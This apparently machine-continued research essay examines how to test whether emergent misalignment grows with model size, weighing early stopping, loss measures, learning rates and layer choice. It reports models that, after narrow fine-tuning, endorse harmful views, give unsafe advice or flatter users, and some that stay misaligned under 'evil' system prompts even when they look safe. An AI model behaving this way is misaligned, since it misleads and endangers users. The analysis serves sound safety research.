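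The disagreement is partly about how much of the task a developer is willing to give up. The step counts also need to be converted to numbers of examples before they are compared. Betley and colleagues' plots run to a little over 300 steps, apparently for one pass through 6,000 examples, which implies fewer than 20 examples per step. Their step 40 would then come after fewer than 800 examples. Schreiber and Goldstein used 128 examples per step, so DeepSeek-V3.1 had trained on 1,024 examples by step 8.

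Late onset also depends on which behaviour the researchers measure. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the code-trained models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with common falsehoods. Thirteen runs, including both seeds of Llama-3.1-8B, became significantly less truthful, compared with seven that became misaligned on the sentence completions. In two of the thirteen, truthfulness fell before the model had learned much of the task, so early stopping couldn't separate the loss of truthfulness from learning the task. A size correlation for truthfulness after code training would be useful, because small models were clearly affected, but the paper doesn't give one.

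### On medical advice, it comes almost at once

In the medical runs, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4 for eleven of the twelve open models, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint. By then, the eleven had made on average 38.6% of their progress, measured by the fall in training loss. The 93% for code measures insecure coding, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A model can lower its loss just by picking up the tone and length of the answers.

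Other work on advice data also finds early changes. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, and the rate of misaligned answers jumped as soon as training began. *Emergent Misalignment*, a checkpoint study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, found that hallucination rose sharply early in training on medical data. Late onset therefore looks like a feature of insecure code, or of how much code differs from the test questions, rather than of emergent misalignment in general.

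The medical results are evidence against overtraining as the explanation for the whole size trend. Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V3.1 both had their last safe checkpoint at step 3, so both trained for almost the entire run after misalignment appeared. If the final level of misalignment depended on the number of steps after onset, the two models should have ended up about equally misaligned. However, the correlation between misalignment and model size was 0.90.

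However, part of the medical effect is probably in-domain behaviour, so the 0.90 may partly reflect larger models learning the training task more thoroughly. TruthfulQA is a somewhat better test of breadth, though some of its questions concern health. Its correlation with size was 0.72 after medical training. All six models of 70B or more became less truthful, but only one of the six smaller models did. These results are probably the study's best evidence that the trend is not just a product of when training stopped.

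### Comparing models at their safe checkpoints

Comparing each model at its last safe checkpoint is a poor test of whether the size trend holds. Schreiber and Goldstein chose those checkpoints because the models showed no significant misalignment there, which removes most of the effect at every size before any comparison is made. They don't report a correlation for these checkpoints.

"Safe" also allows for different amounts of misalignment in different models. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended with an effect of 1.34 points, which was not significant ($p = 0.205$), while Qwen3-235B's effect of 1.02 points was highly significant. A DeepSeek base checkpoint could therefore count as safe with a larger measured effect than a Qwen checkpoint that counts as misaligned.

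Stopping every model at the same task progress would be fairer. If they all stopped at 90% progress, DeepSeek-V3.1 would probably lose nearly all of its effect, which is the largest among the open models, since on seed 100 the gap stayed near zero until step 8, when the model was at 93%. Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-70B might each still show some misalignment on seed 200, but most of the trend on code would quite possibly disappear. The comparison would still be imperfect because the formula sets each model's own final performance at 100%, so a model that ends up writing insecure code in 90% of cases and one that does so in 50% both count as having fully learned the task.

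Early stopping may also hide misalignment without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein tested early-stopped models with system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for its secure twin and 74% for the fully trained model. Across the malicious, evil and insecure-code prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, closer to the fully trained model's 52–53% than to the secure twin's 21–27%. Qwen3-235B had therefore already changed at a checkpoint that looked safe under ordinary prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites this result as a limit on its own claims.

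An internal sign of onset would avoid the need to choose prompts, but the leading candidate looks unreliable. Earlier work reported that a LoRA adapter's weights suddenly began moving in a different direction around the time a model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues trained one model on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They saw this change at about step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, and it did not consistently track the model's behaviour.

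The most direct test would be to train the small models for longer instead. If they are only behind, several more epochs on insecure code should bring them up to the level of the large ones. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped every model after one epoch, so their results don't show whether this happens. The closest evidence is in Betley and colleagues' supplement, where the log-probability of misaligned choices plateaued when Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was trained beyond one epoch. If smaller models level off in the same way, extra steps alone won't close the gap, but nobody has shown that the 4B and 8B models at the bottom of the trend do level off.

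## Final loss and how well the narrow task was learned

The number of training steps is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. To compare models that have learned the same amount, researchers measure learning by training loss, held-out loss or the in-domain rate. These measures can give different results, so the choice of measure affects which models count as equal.

Training loss is the cross-entropy on the examples the model trains on. Held-out loss is the cross-entropy on examples from the same dataset that the model doesn't train on, such as the 600 that Schreiber and Goldstein set aside. The in-domain rate measures the model's behaviour rather than its loss.

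During the first epoch, training loss and held-out loss are almost the same, because the software computes the loss on each batch before the model has learned from it. The two differ in later epochs, or when researchers measure the loss on the training data again after the run, as Zhang and colleagues did. In those cases, a model can reach a low training loss by memorizing particular answers. Larger models probably memorize more, so matching models on training loss could pair a large model that has memorized some of the data with a small one that has learned the general pattern better.

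Loss can also fall without much change in the trained behaviour. Loss is averaged over every token, but in an answer that tells a patient to skip the hospital, only a few tokens make the advice dangerous. The rest carry grammar, tone and medical vocabulary, and a model can lower its loss a lot by predicting them better.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, split the loss on a correct multiple-choice answer exactly into two terms, measured in bits. The format term is the loss on giving any of the listed options, and the decision term is the loss on picking the correct one among them. For a model that gives every token the same probability, the loss on a correct answer to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, is about 135 bits, of which the format term accounts for 95.5. Accuracy depends only on the decision term. The in-domain rate is more like accuracy,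 since it depends on whether the advice is unsafe and not on its wording. Nobody can compute the same split exactly for free-form advice, because too many different sentences express the same recommendation.

Once a model gives unsafe answers 98% of the time, the in-domain rate can hardly rise any further, even if the loss is still falling.

### Why equal losses can mean unequal learning

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to an answer, so each has a total loss of 90 on it. If one tokenizer splits the answer into 60 tokens and the other into 75, the losses per token are 1.5 and 1.2. The second model looks better, though both predict the answer equally well. Models in one family usually share a tokenizer, so this mostly affects comparisons between families, such as Llama and Qwen.

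The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) gives the standard argument for it: the byte count belongs to the raw text and is the same for every tokenizer, so bits per byte are directly comparable. Schaeffer and Koyejo disagree. They write the measure as a product:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{token}}$$

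A larger vocabulary cuts the text into fewer tokens, but an untrained model then spreads its probability over more candidates and has a higher loss on each token. The two effects don't cancel, and on English web text untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Vocabulary size isn't the only factor, since two released tokenizers that both have 200,000 tokens differ by 0.88 bits per byte on an untrained model.

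Bits per byte doesn't become much more informative about ability after training. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared it with scores on four benchmarks, using models that share one 24-layer design but have 85 different tokenizers. The strongest correlation was −0.30. Equal bits per byte are therefore weak evidence of equal learning across model families. Loss may still be useful for comparing checkpoints of one model, since the models in this study differ mainly in their tokenizers. Subtracting each model's starting value would help only if the advantage from its tokenizer stays constant during fine-tuning.

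Two models with the same tokenizer may still start from different losses. Suppose a large model starts at 1.2 and a small one at 1.6, and training brings both to 1.0. They now predict the training answers equally well, but fine-tuning has changed the small model more. If breadth depends on how far fine-tuning moves a model, the small model's generalization will look broader than it should. If the models are instead matched on the drop in loss, at 0.4 each, the large model ends at 0.8 and the small one at 1.2, so the large model is much better at the task.

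A given drop in loss also takes more training the lower the loss already is. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, had to deal with this when they compared models from 50M to 5B parameters on several kinds of text. They convert each loss into the number of training steps that a baseline model needs to reach it. To do so, they record the baseline's loss about 100 times during training, fit a power law to the curve, and invert it:

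$$L(s) = A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad s(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

Here $s$ is the training step, $\ell$ is the loss to convert, and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ come from the fit. With invented values of $A = 2$, $s_0 = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the baseline reaches a loss of 1.0 at step 32, 0.9 at step 54 and 0.8 at step 98. The second drop of 0.1 takes twice as many steps as the first, which the raw losses don't show.

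Roland and colleagues use this for pretraining and fit a separate baseline for each model size. Their final figure, the compute ratio, is a model's equivalent steps divided by the baseline's at the end of the baseline's run. A ratio of 0.5 therefore means half the training of a baseline of the same size, so models of different sizes can have the same ratio without having learned the same amount. For comparing sizes in fine-tuning, a single reference model would make more sense. An experimenter could then say, for example, that a 70B model after 40 steps has reached the loss that the 8B model reaches after 150.

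The conversion from loss to steps could be unreliable at the low losses that matter most. Roland and colleagues leave a loss floor out of their formula so that every positive loss corresponds to some number of steps. But *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) distinguishes small models that are undertrained, and catch up with more data, from small models that never reach the larger model's loss. For a model that can't reach that loss, the formula would still return a meaningless number of steps. A short fine-tuning run also provides far fewer points for the fit than a pretraining run.

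### Loss and misalignment in 32B models

Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the tokenizer problem by comparing runs of the same model. They trained adapters on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its coding variant and Phi-4, a 14B model from Microsoft. Their data included insecure code, bad advice on finance, medicine and car maintenance, and human-written chemistry answers from Stack Overflow's network of question sites. Training on the most downvoted chemistry answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted ones also caused it, to a lesser degree.

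In most of their runs, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as training loss fell, so each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment. This makes loss a useful control variable within one model and dataset. It worked less well for Phi-4 on risky financial advice, where the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off. After that point, lightly and heavily trained models have nearly the same loss.

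Zhang and colleagues then looked for exceptions by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning schedules, which set how the learning rate changes during a run. They tested 29 schedules, according to the workshop version of the paper. Some lowered the rate smoothly along a cosine curve, with or without restarts, and others cycled it up and down. For every pair of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than the other, they computed the difference in alignment score, and they reported the largest. A large difference would mean that, under some schedule, the model had learned the bad advice without becoming broadly misaligned.

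| Test questions | Number of questions | Largest difference in alignment score (0–100 scale) | Correlation of loss with alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original emergent misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 | 0.83 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| Questions about harm | 320 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

The 16-point difference on the original 24 questions is probably noise. Cutting the other two sets to 24 questions raised their largest differences to 10 and 14 points. A study of model size that uses only the original 24 questions could easily find a difference this large by chance.

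No schedule clearly beat the trend, but testing 29 schedules may have amounted to little more than comparing two learning rates. The training curves come from rates of $10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$, and the cyclic schedules that shared a rate had very similar losses. On general user questions, the correlation of 0.51 means that loss accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

None of this shows whether models of different sizes would be equally misaligned at equal loss. Two of the three models have 32B parameters and belong to the same family, and the third, Phi-4, differs from them in both size and developer.

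### One line for five models

Mukherjee and colleagues come closer to answering that question, because they match on behaviour and use models from four families: Qwen2.5 at 7B and 14B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B. Falcon Mamba-7B is a state-space model, which processes text quite differently from transformers, the design behind nearly all other language models.

They trained the models to give unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports, then tested each on the other subject and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. For sycophancy, they trained on legal or medical questions and tested on the other subject, finance, security and sport. The two experiments give 18 pairs of training and test domains. The baseline run used 2,048 examples for one epoch. A Qwen model judged the answers, and they dropped any test in which at least a quarter of the answers were gibberish.

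The learning rate ranged from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$, so some runs learned almost nothing and others reached in-domain rates of up to 98%. Out-of-domain rates rose with in-domain rates, roughly along the shared probit line. Separate fits for each model had a median $R^2$ of 0.93 for unsafe advice and 0.97 for sycophancy.

Regularization, which limits how much training can change the weights, didn't help models learn the narrow task with less spread. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slope changed by at most 0.13 across all settings of weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. Settings that reduced the spread mostly did so by reducing how much the model learned.

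Similar lines appear in other settings. Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that many kinds of image classifiers fall on a shared line in plots of accuracy on new kinds of data against accuracy on familiar data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that, in pretraining, the relation between a model's losses on two datasets depends mainly on the training data, and that even switching from Llama to the very different Mamba architecture has little effect. These findings make it more plausible that the line for unsafe advice also depends more on the data than on the model, but they concern accuracy and loss, not unwanted behaviour after fine-tuning.

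### How closely the models follow it

A high $R^2$ is easier to get when the data cover a wide range, and these rates run from near zero to 98%. The line's error in predicting a model left out of the fit is more informative. That error was typically about 10 percentage points for both personas. It rose only to about 11 when Mukherjee and colleagues left out a whole family, so that neither Qwen model could help predict the other.

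Ten points is good for a prediction across families, but it is too coarse to rule out a moderate effect of model size. If a 14B model generalized five points more broadly than a 7B one at every level of learning, this test probably wouldn't detect it.

In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the held-out $R^2$ was negative, meaning the line predicted worse than the left-out model's own average would have. The most striking failure was OLMo-3-7B from sports to cooking, with a score of −6.81. The error was only 14 points, and the score is so low partly because the model's cooking answers hardly changed from run to run. OLMo-3-7B also breaks the pattern with its unusually flat slope from sports to medicine. No sycophancy test had a negative score.

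The evidence is also uneven across sizes. The learning-rate sweep covered all five models, but the sweeps of training-set size, number of epochs, batch size and weight decay covered only Qwen2.5-14B. The finding that longer training moves a model along the line therefore comes from one model. This matters because training a small model for longer is the obvious way to match it to a large one. The Qwen pair are also the only models that differ in size within a family, and they differ by only a factor of two.

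The in-domain rate depends heavily on the judge. Mukherjee and colleagues rescored 547,156 answers on medicine and home repairs with the questions and cut-offs from the original emergent misalignment study. Their own judge had rated 25.4% of the answers unsafe, while the original study's method rated 4.3% misaligned. The highest in-domain rate fell from 98% to 25%. The points lay near a line under both methods, so the pattern isn't an artefact of one judge. But a 7B model at 20% in one paper and a 32B model at 20% in another may have learned the narrow task to very different degrees.

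### Training only some layers changes the slope

Mukherjee and colleagues found that training different layers can move a model off the line. They trained only three of a model's layers at a time and froze the rest. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a flatter line than training the first three in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three.

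To check this without fitted lines, they paired runs of the same model whose in-domain rates were within two percentage points of each other. Across all 1,450 comparisons, the late-layer run's out-of-domain rate was only about 2 points lower at the median. Many of these runs had barely learned the task, so they had little learned behavior to generalize. Among the 376 comparisons where both in-domain rates were at least 50%, the median difference was 28 points, and the late-layer run had the lower out-of-domain rate in 94% of them.

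This is evidence that matching runs on the in-domain rate still reveals real differences between training methods in how far the behaviour spreads, provided that the models have learned the task well. A comparison of model sizes should therefore include runs with high in-domain rates. Mukherjee and colleagues paired runs only within a model, but the same procedure would work between the 7B and 14B Qwen models.

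The depth effect is not universal. For sycophancy, early and late layers gave nearly the same line, on which the out-of-domain rate about equals the in-domain rate. A model that learned to flatter people about legal questions flattered them about as often on everything else tested. But the depth effect did appear when Qwen2.5-14B was trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, a task with no persona.

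Nobody knows why depth matters. When the researchers added an "unsafe" direction to the model's internal activity without training the model, doing so at the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. These results don't support one possible explanation, that certain layers hold the features behind broadly unsafe behaviour.

To compare model sizes, researchers must train the same parts of the large and small models. Which parts count as the same is slightly ambiguous, because three layers are 11% of the 7B Qwen model's 28 layers and 6% of the 14B model's 48. Choosing where to place an adapter could raise the same problem.

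### How a size trend can vanish

Here is an invented example of what the line implies for model size. Suppose that for some pair of domains

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = -1.2 + 0.8\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

and that a fixed recipe brings a small model to an in-domain rate of 60% and a large one to 95%. The probit of 60% is 0.25, which gives $-1.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = -1.0$, or an out-of-domain rate of about 16%. The probit of 95% is 1.64, which gives 0.12, or about 55%. In-domain, the large model shows the behaviour about one and a half times as often as the small one. Out of domain, it does so more than three times as often, and a reader who saw only the out-of-domain rates would conclude that the large model generalizes in a different way.

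As in the earlier example of two models on one line, the gap disappears if further training brings the small model to 95% as well.

If size had a separate effect, the large model's line would differ from the small model's, with a higher intercept, a steeper slope, or both. The table gives out-of-domain rates for a small model on the line above and for two hypothetical large models, one with an intercept of −0.79 and one with a slope of 1.05.

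| In-domain rate | Small model | Large model, higher intercept | Large model, steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | 28% | 18% |
| 80% | 30% | 45% | 38% |
| 95% | 55% | 70% | 70% |

A comparison at 60% alone would miss the steeper slope almost entirely, and one at 95% alone couldn't tell the two large models apart. The experiment needs several levels of learning at each size. With enough sizes from one family, an experimenter could estimate the effect by adding size to the equation:

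$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}) + c\,S + e\,S\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

As before, $S$ is the logarithm of size. A positive $c$ means that the line shifts upwards in larger models, and a positive $e$ means that it gets steeper. If both are close to zero, size affects generalization only through how well the model learns the narrow task. The five models of Mukherjee and colleagues are too similar in size to estimate either coefficient with any confidence.

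Models have to be matched closely on the in-domain rate when that rate is near 100%. On the invented line, a two-point error in the in-domain rate changes the expected out-of-domain rate by about one point at 60%, but by seven points between 95% and 97%. With the 256 medical questions that Mukherjee and colleagues used, a measured rate of 95% has a standard error of 1.4 points from chance alone.

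When the large model usually learns more, models matched on test score can still differ in how well they learned the task. Suppose that the small model's true rate is 73% and the large one's is 77%, but both happen to score 75% on the test. The large model has still learned more, and its extra breadth will look like an effect of size. Testing the matched models again on fresh questions would expose the difference.

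The line also may not extend to insecure code. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether bad advice on one subject leads to bad advice on another, and those tasks are much more alike than writing insecure code and endorsing violence. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had nearly finished learning to write insecure code before its misalignment appeared. A plot of its out-of-domain rate against its in-domain rate would turn sharply upward at the right-hand edge. The probit transform might straighten part of that curve, because it stretches rates near 100%. On the invented line, going from 93% to 99% in-domain raises the out-of-domain rate from 49% to 75%. But that line already predicts a lot of misalignment at 93%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost none at a similar point in its learning.

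Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints could help settle this. Plotting their raw code security scores against alignment would show whether the 70B and 671B models follow the same path. The checkpoints would also let researchers match the two models by stopping the large one early instead of training the small one for longer. If all that matters is how well each model learned the narrow task, both ways of matching should give the same answer.

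## Learning rate

A learning rate that is too low leaves a model behaving much as it did before fine-tuning. If the rate is too high, each step overshoots, and the loss can end up higher than it started. When a small and a large model are trained at the same rate, either problem can affect one more than the other, and the difference can be mistaken for an effect of model size.

### How a shared rate can create a trend

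Suppose a small model learns a task best at a rate of $10^{-3}$ and a large one at $3 \times 10^{-4}$. At its best rate, each reaches an in-domain rate of 90%. Away from it, each learns less:

$$Q = 90 - 30\,(\log_{10}\eta - \log_{10}\eta^{*})^2$$

Here $Q$ is the in-domain rate in percent, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\eta^{*}$ is the model's best learning rate. The numbers are invented, and the two models are equally good learners.

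| Shared learning rate | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 60% | 83% |
| $5.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 88% | 88% |
| $3 \times 10^{-3}$ | 83% | 60% |

An experimenter who picked a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ would find that the larger model learns more, and one who picked $3 \times 10^{-3}$ would find that the smaller model does. If breadth of generalization depends on in-domain learning, breadth will show the same false trends.

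### Shared, scaled and tuned rates

A shared learning rate suits a comparison of models under one fixed recipe, ideally repeated at two or three rates. Comparing each model under its own best recipe requires tuning the rate per model, usually by trying several and keeping the one with the lowest held-out loss on the narrow task. Earlier fine-tuning research often showed the benefits of proposed improvements on LoRA only under fixed or narrowly tuned settings, so *Learning Rate Matters* re-tests nine of them with wide searches over learning rates and other settings.

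A scaling rule is a substitute for tuning that takes less compute. It predicts each model's best learning rate from its width or parameter count, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment. Any error in the rule that grows with model size confounds the comparison.

For matched learning, the models' learning rates can differ, but every model has to reach the chosen in-domain rate. Tuned learning rates are a sensible starting point. The match is worth repeating at a second learning rate, because models that learned the task equally well at different learning rates may differ in how broadly they generalize.

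### How the best rate changes with size

The most thorough recent evidence comes from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) of Baseten, which hosts AI models. They trained six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B and three Llama models from 1B to 8B on four customer datasets. Each run used 5,000 examples for one epoch. They tried five learning rates with LoRA adapters and four with full fine-tuning, at several batch sizes, for a planned total of 1,008 runs.

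The best learning rate for LoRA was about $10^{-3}$ at every size in both model families. Using that rate everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) compared with tuning each case separately. The best rate for full fine-tuning was about $3 \times 10^{-5}$. It may fall slightly with size, but the data are too noisy to tell.

If this holds for other tasks, a shared LoRA rate near $10^{-3}$ allows a fair comparison of models from 0.6B to 32B. A shared rate of $3 \times 10^{-3}$ does not, because training at that rate was unstable mostly in the larger models. None of the 16 runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest Llama model in the study, beat the untrained model at that rate. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to larger models having lower best rates, which seems to conflict with their finding that the best rate is flat. Both could be roughly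 true, because neighbouring rates on their grid differ by a factor of about three, so they could easily have missed a smaller shift.

Thinking Machines, an AI company that runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, does find such a shift in Llama models. Thinking Machines' *SL hyperparams*, a page of advice on supervised learning, gives this formula for the best rate:

$$\eta^{*} = 5 \times 10^{-5} \cdot M \cdot \left(\frac{2000}{H}\right)^{P}$$

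$H$ is the model's hidden size, or width, and $M$ is 10 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning. The exponent $P$ is 0.0775 for Qwen and 0.781 for Llama. The recommended rate is only 7% lower for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen3-1.7B. The 70B Llama model is four times as wide as the 1B model, and its recommended rate is a third as high.

The two results conflict less than they seem. O'Neill and colleagues' largest Llama model is only twice as wide as their smallest, so the formula predicts that the best learning rates for the two differ by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than one step on their grid. I would not assume that the best rate stays the same across sizes in a comparison that includes a 70B Llama model.

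Some studies of breadth may have used learning rates that were too low for some of their models. Domingues and colleagues trained all eight of their models with adapters at $10^{-5}$, which is a hundredth of the best rate O'Neill and colleagues found and below the lowest rate they tried for LoRA. The two studies used different tasks and adapters, however, and Zhang and colleagues produced broad misalignment in a 32B model at $10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$, so such rates work for some models. A size comparison would need to check whether $10^{-5}$ works equally well for much smaller ones. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports that the best learning rate can also depend on the adapter. As the adapter's rank increases, the best learning rate either stays about constant or falls proportionally, depending on how the experimenter scales and initializes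 the adapter.

### The ratio between LoRA and full fine-tuning

Experimenters often multiply a known full fine-tuning learning rate by a fixed factor to get a LoRA rate. This will give some models the wrong learning rate if the right factor depends on model size, as will using a factor that grows with size if the right one is constant.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines, reports that the best learning rate for LoRA is 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The estimate comes from a sweep of 14 Llama and Qwen models, and the ratio showed no sign of depending on model size. For runs of under about 100 steps, the post tentatively suggests a ratio of 15. One of the LoRA adapter's two matrices starts at zero, so changes to the other have almost no effect at first, and the effective learning rate rises during training. A short run spends a larger share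 of its steps in this slow phase, so it needs a higher rate.

The company's documentation used to give very different numbers. In a copy from December 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* put the factor at 20 to 100, depending on model size, with 32 for Llama-3.2-1B and 128 for Llama-3.1-70B. These numbers almost certainly come from a theoretical formula that the blog post derives and then rejects:

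$$\frac{\eta^{*}_{\text{LoRA}}}{\eta^{*}_{\text{full}}} = \frac{H}{2\alpha}$$

With the company's standard alpha of 32 and widths of 2,048 and 8,192, the formula gives exactly 32 and 128. But the ratio measured in the blog post stayed near 10 regardless of width. By July 2026, the *LoRA Primer* also gave a factor of about 10 for all sizes. Thinking Machines' reference page for the function that returns the factor now describes the model name and alpha as "currently unused", which fits this explanation.

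Using the old factors would have confounded a comparison across model sizes. If the true ratio is 10, the 1B model would have trained at about 3 times its best learning rate and the 70B model at about 13 times its own. The larger model might then have seemed to generalize more broadly because each step changed its weights too much, or it might have broken down.

O'Neill and colleagues report a ratio of about 33. Their grid allowed only ratios of roughly 10, 30 and 100, so this result is one step from 10 and the disagreement is smaller than it looks. They also lowered the learning rate during each run, while Thinking Machines kept it constant.

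Scaling rules still differ in how much they lower the learning rate as models grow. Besides the formula based on width, Thinking Machines' software includes a multiplier for full fine-tuning that falls with the square root of the parameter count. From Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-32B, this multiplier lowers the rate by a factor of more than four, while the width formula lowers it by 7%. Across the open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, a square-root rule would give the 671B models a thirteenth of the rate of the 4B model. Setting the rate too low for the largest models would probably hide some of their misalignment, and setting it too high would probably exaggerate it. Thinking Machines has calibrated the width formula only for Llama and Qwen, so there is no calibrated version for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the largest effect in the study.

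### What larger models learn at good rates

Once every model has a suitable rate, larger models still reach a lower loss in the same number of steps. O'Neill and colleagues fitted the loss of the six Qwen3 models at fixed default settings, including a rate of $10^{-3}$ for LoRA and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + A N^{-\beta}$$

$N$ is the parameter count and $L_\infty$ is the floor that the loss approaches. The exponent $\beta$ was 0.31–0.40 for LoRA and 0.40–0.51 for full fine-tuning, depending on the dataset. When $\beta$ is 0.35, a tenfold increase in size cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 55%. The exponents are uncertain because there were only six sizes, but the loss fell with size on all four datasets.

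This is good evidence that model size affects loss, the half of the mediating path that Zhang and colleagues' experiments couldn't test. A mistuned learning rate is also unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the default LoRA rate gave a loss averaging only 0.0008 nats higher than the best rate on the grid. However, larger models also predict the text better before fine-tuning, so a lower final loss doesn't prove that they learned more from the examples.

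It may be hard to train a small model to the same loss as a large one. In O'Neill and colleagues' runs on 5,000 examples, held-out loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, faster in a 1.7B model than in the 8B models. Adding new examples worked better than repeating old ones. Tripling the number of distinct examples cut the loss by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another, and each percentage was nearly the same at 4B, 8B and 14B.

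They also tested which parameter count best describes a mixture-of-experts model. For three such models, the best match to the curve for ordinary Qwen3 models was the geometric mean of the total and active counts:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sqrt{N_{\text{total}} \times N_{\text{active}}}$$

A model with 30.5B total and 3.3B active parameters therefore fine-tunes roughly like an ordinary 10B model. For the 235B model, the formula gives about 72B, well above the 32B of the largest model on the fitted curve.

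Schreiber and Goldstein's size trend looked much weaker when measured by active parameters. Measuring their mixture-of-experts models by the geometric mean of total and active parameters helps with this weakness. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, becomes a 158B model. Recalculated from the average effects, the correlation between size and misalignment across the twelve open models is then 0.84, or 0.74 on a log scale, almost the same as with total parameters. But the geometric mean was chosen to predict loss, and nobody has shown that it is also the right measure of size for studying how broadly fine-tuning generalizes.

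### GPT-4o at a lower rate

In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, described earlier, cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 0.03 times the default shrank the alignment gap by 76.5% but barely reduced task performance. A size comparison that matched two models on task performance but trained them at very different rates could therefore find a large difference in breadth that had nothing to do with size. The result is also hard to reconcile with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the learning rate mostly moves a model along a shared line, on which such a small loss of task performance should bring only a small fall in misalignment.

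A likely reason is that misalignment from insecure code tends to appear late in training. A much lower rate would then work like early stopping, so GPT-4o would learn the task but develop little of the misalignment. But Schreiber and Goldstein tried only one reduced rate on one model. Testing a few rates between 0.03 and 1 would show whether misalignment rises gradually or suddenly as the rate increases, and repeating this on GPT-4o-mini would begin to show whether the pattern depends on model size.

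### A size trend that changed with the rate

An experiment on negotiation shows how much a shared learning rate can matter. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four of Google's Gemma 4 models to act as sellers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that earned higher rewards. The reward depended mainly on how good a deal the seller got. They then tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations against two buyers it had not met in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

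They first trained every model at a shared rate of $10^{-6}$, then again at three times that rate. The table gives each model's gain over its untrained version, on a scale where no deal scores −0.3 and the best possible deal scores 1. The last two columns cover used-car sales, which were absent from training, so they are the closest the study comes to testing how broadly the training generalizes.

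| Size | Shared rate, 104 steps | Tripled rate, 56 steps | Car sales, shared rate | Car sales, tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.006 | 0.059 |
| 4.5B | 0.023 | 0.089 | −0.003 | 0.042 |
| 12B | 0.063 | 0.076 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| 31B | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

At the shared learning rate, the overall gain rises steadily with model size. At the tripled rate, the 2.3B model still gains least, but there is no upward trend from 4.5B to 31B. The shared-rate results alone could therefore suggest, misleadingly, that small models can't learn to negotiate. The larger models have higher final scores at both rates, but they also scored higher before training.

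According to the training logs, the shared rate had barely changed the smallest model. Tabacof and Joglekar tracked the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. After 104 steps at the shared rate, it was 0.009 for the 2.3B model and 0.049 for the 31B model. Tripling the rate brought the 2.3B model to 0.047, about as far as the 31B model had moved at the shared rate, but the 2.3B model had gained only half as much. The comparison is rough because the readings come from different points in training, but it suggests that the shared rate wasn't the small model's only disadvantage.

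Compute was another possible explanation. Every model trained for the same number of steps, but each step takes more compute in a larger model, so the 31B model used 6 to 13 times as much compute as the 2.3B model. To separate the effect of learning rate from that of compute, Tabacof and Joglekar compared 56 steps at the tripled rate with 104 steps at the shared rate for each size. The 2.3B and 4.5B models did better with the higher rate, by 0.036 and 0.065, despite using roughly half the compute. The 12B and 31B models showed no detectable difference.

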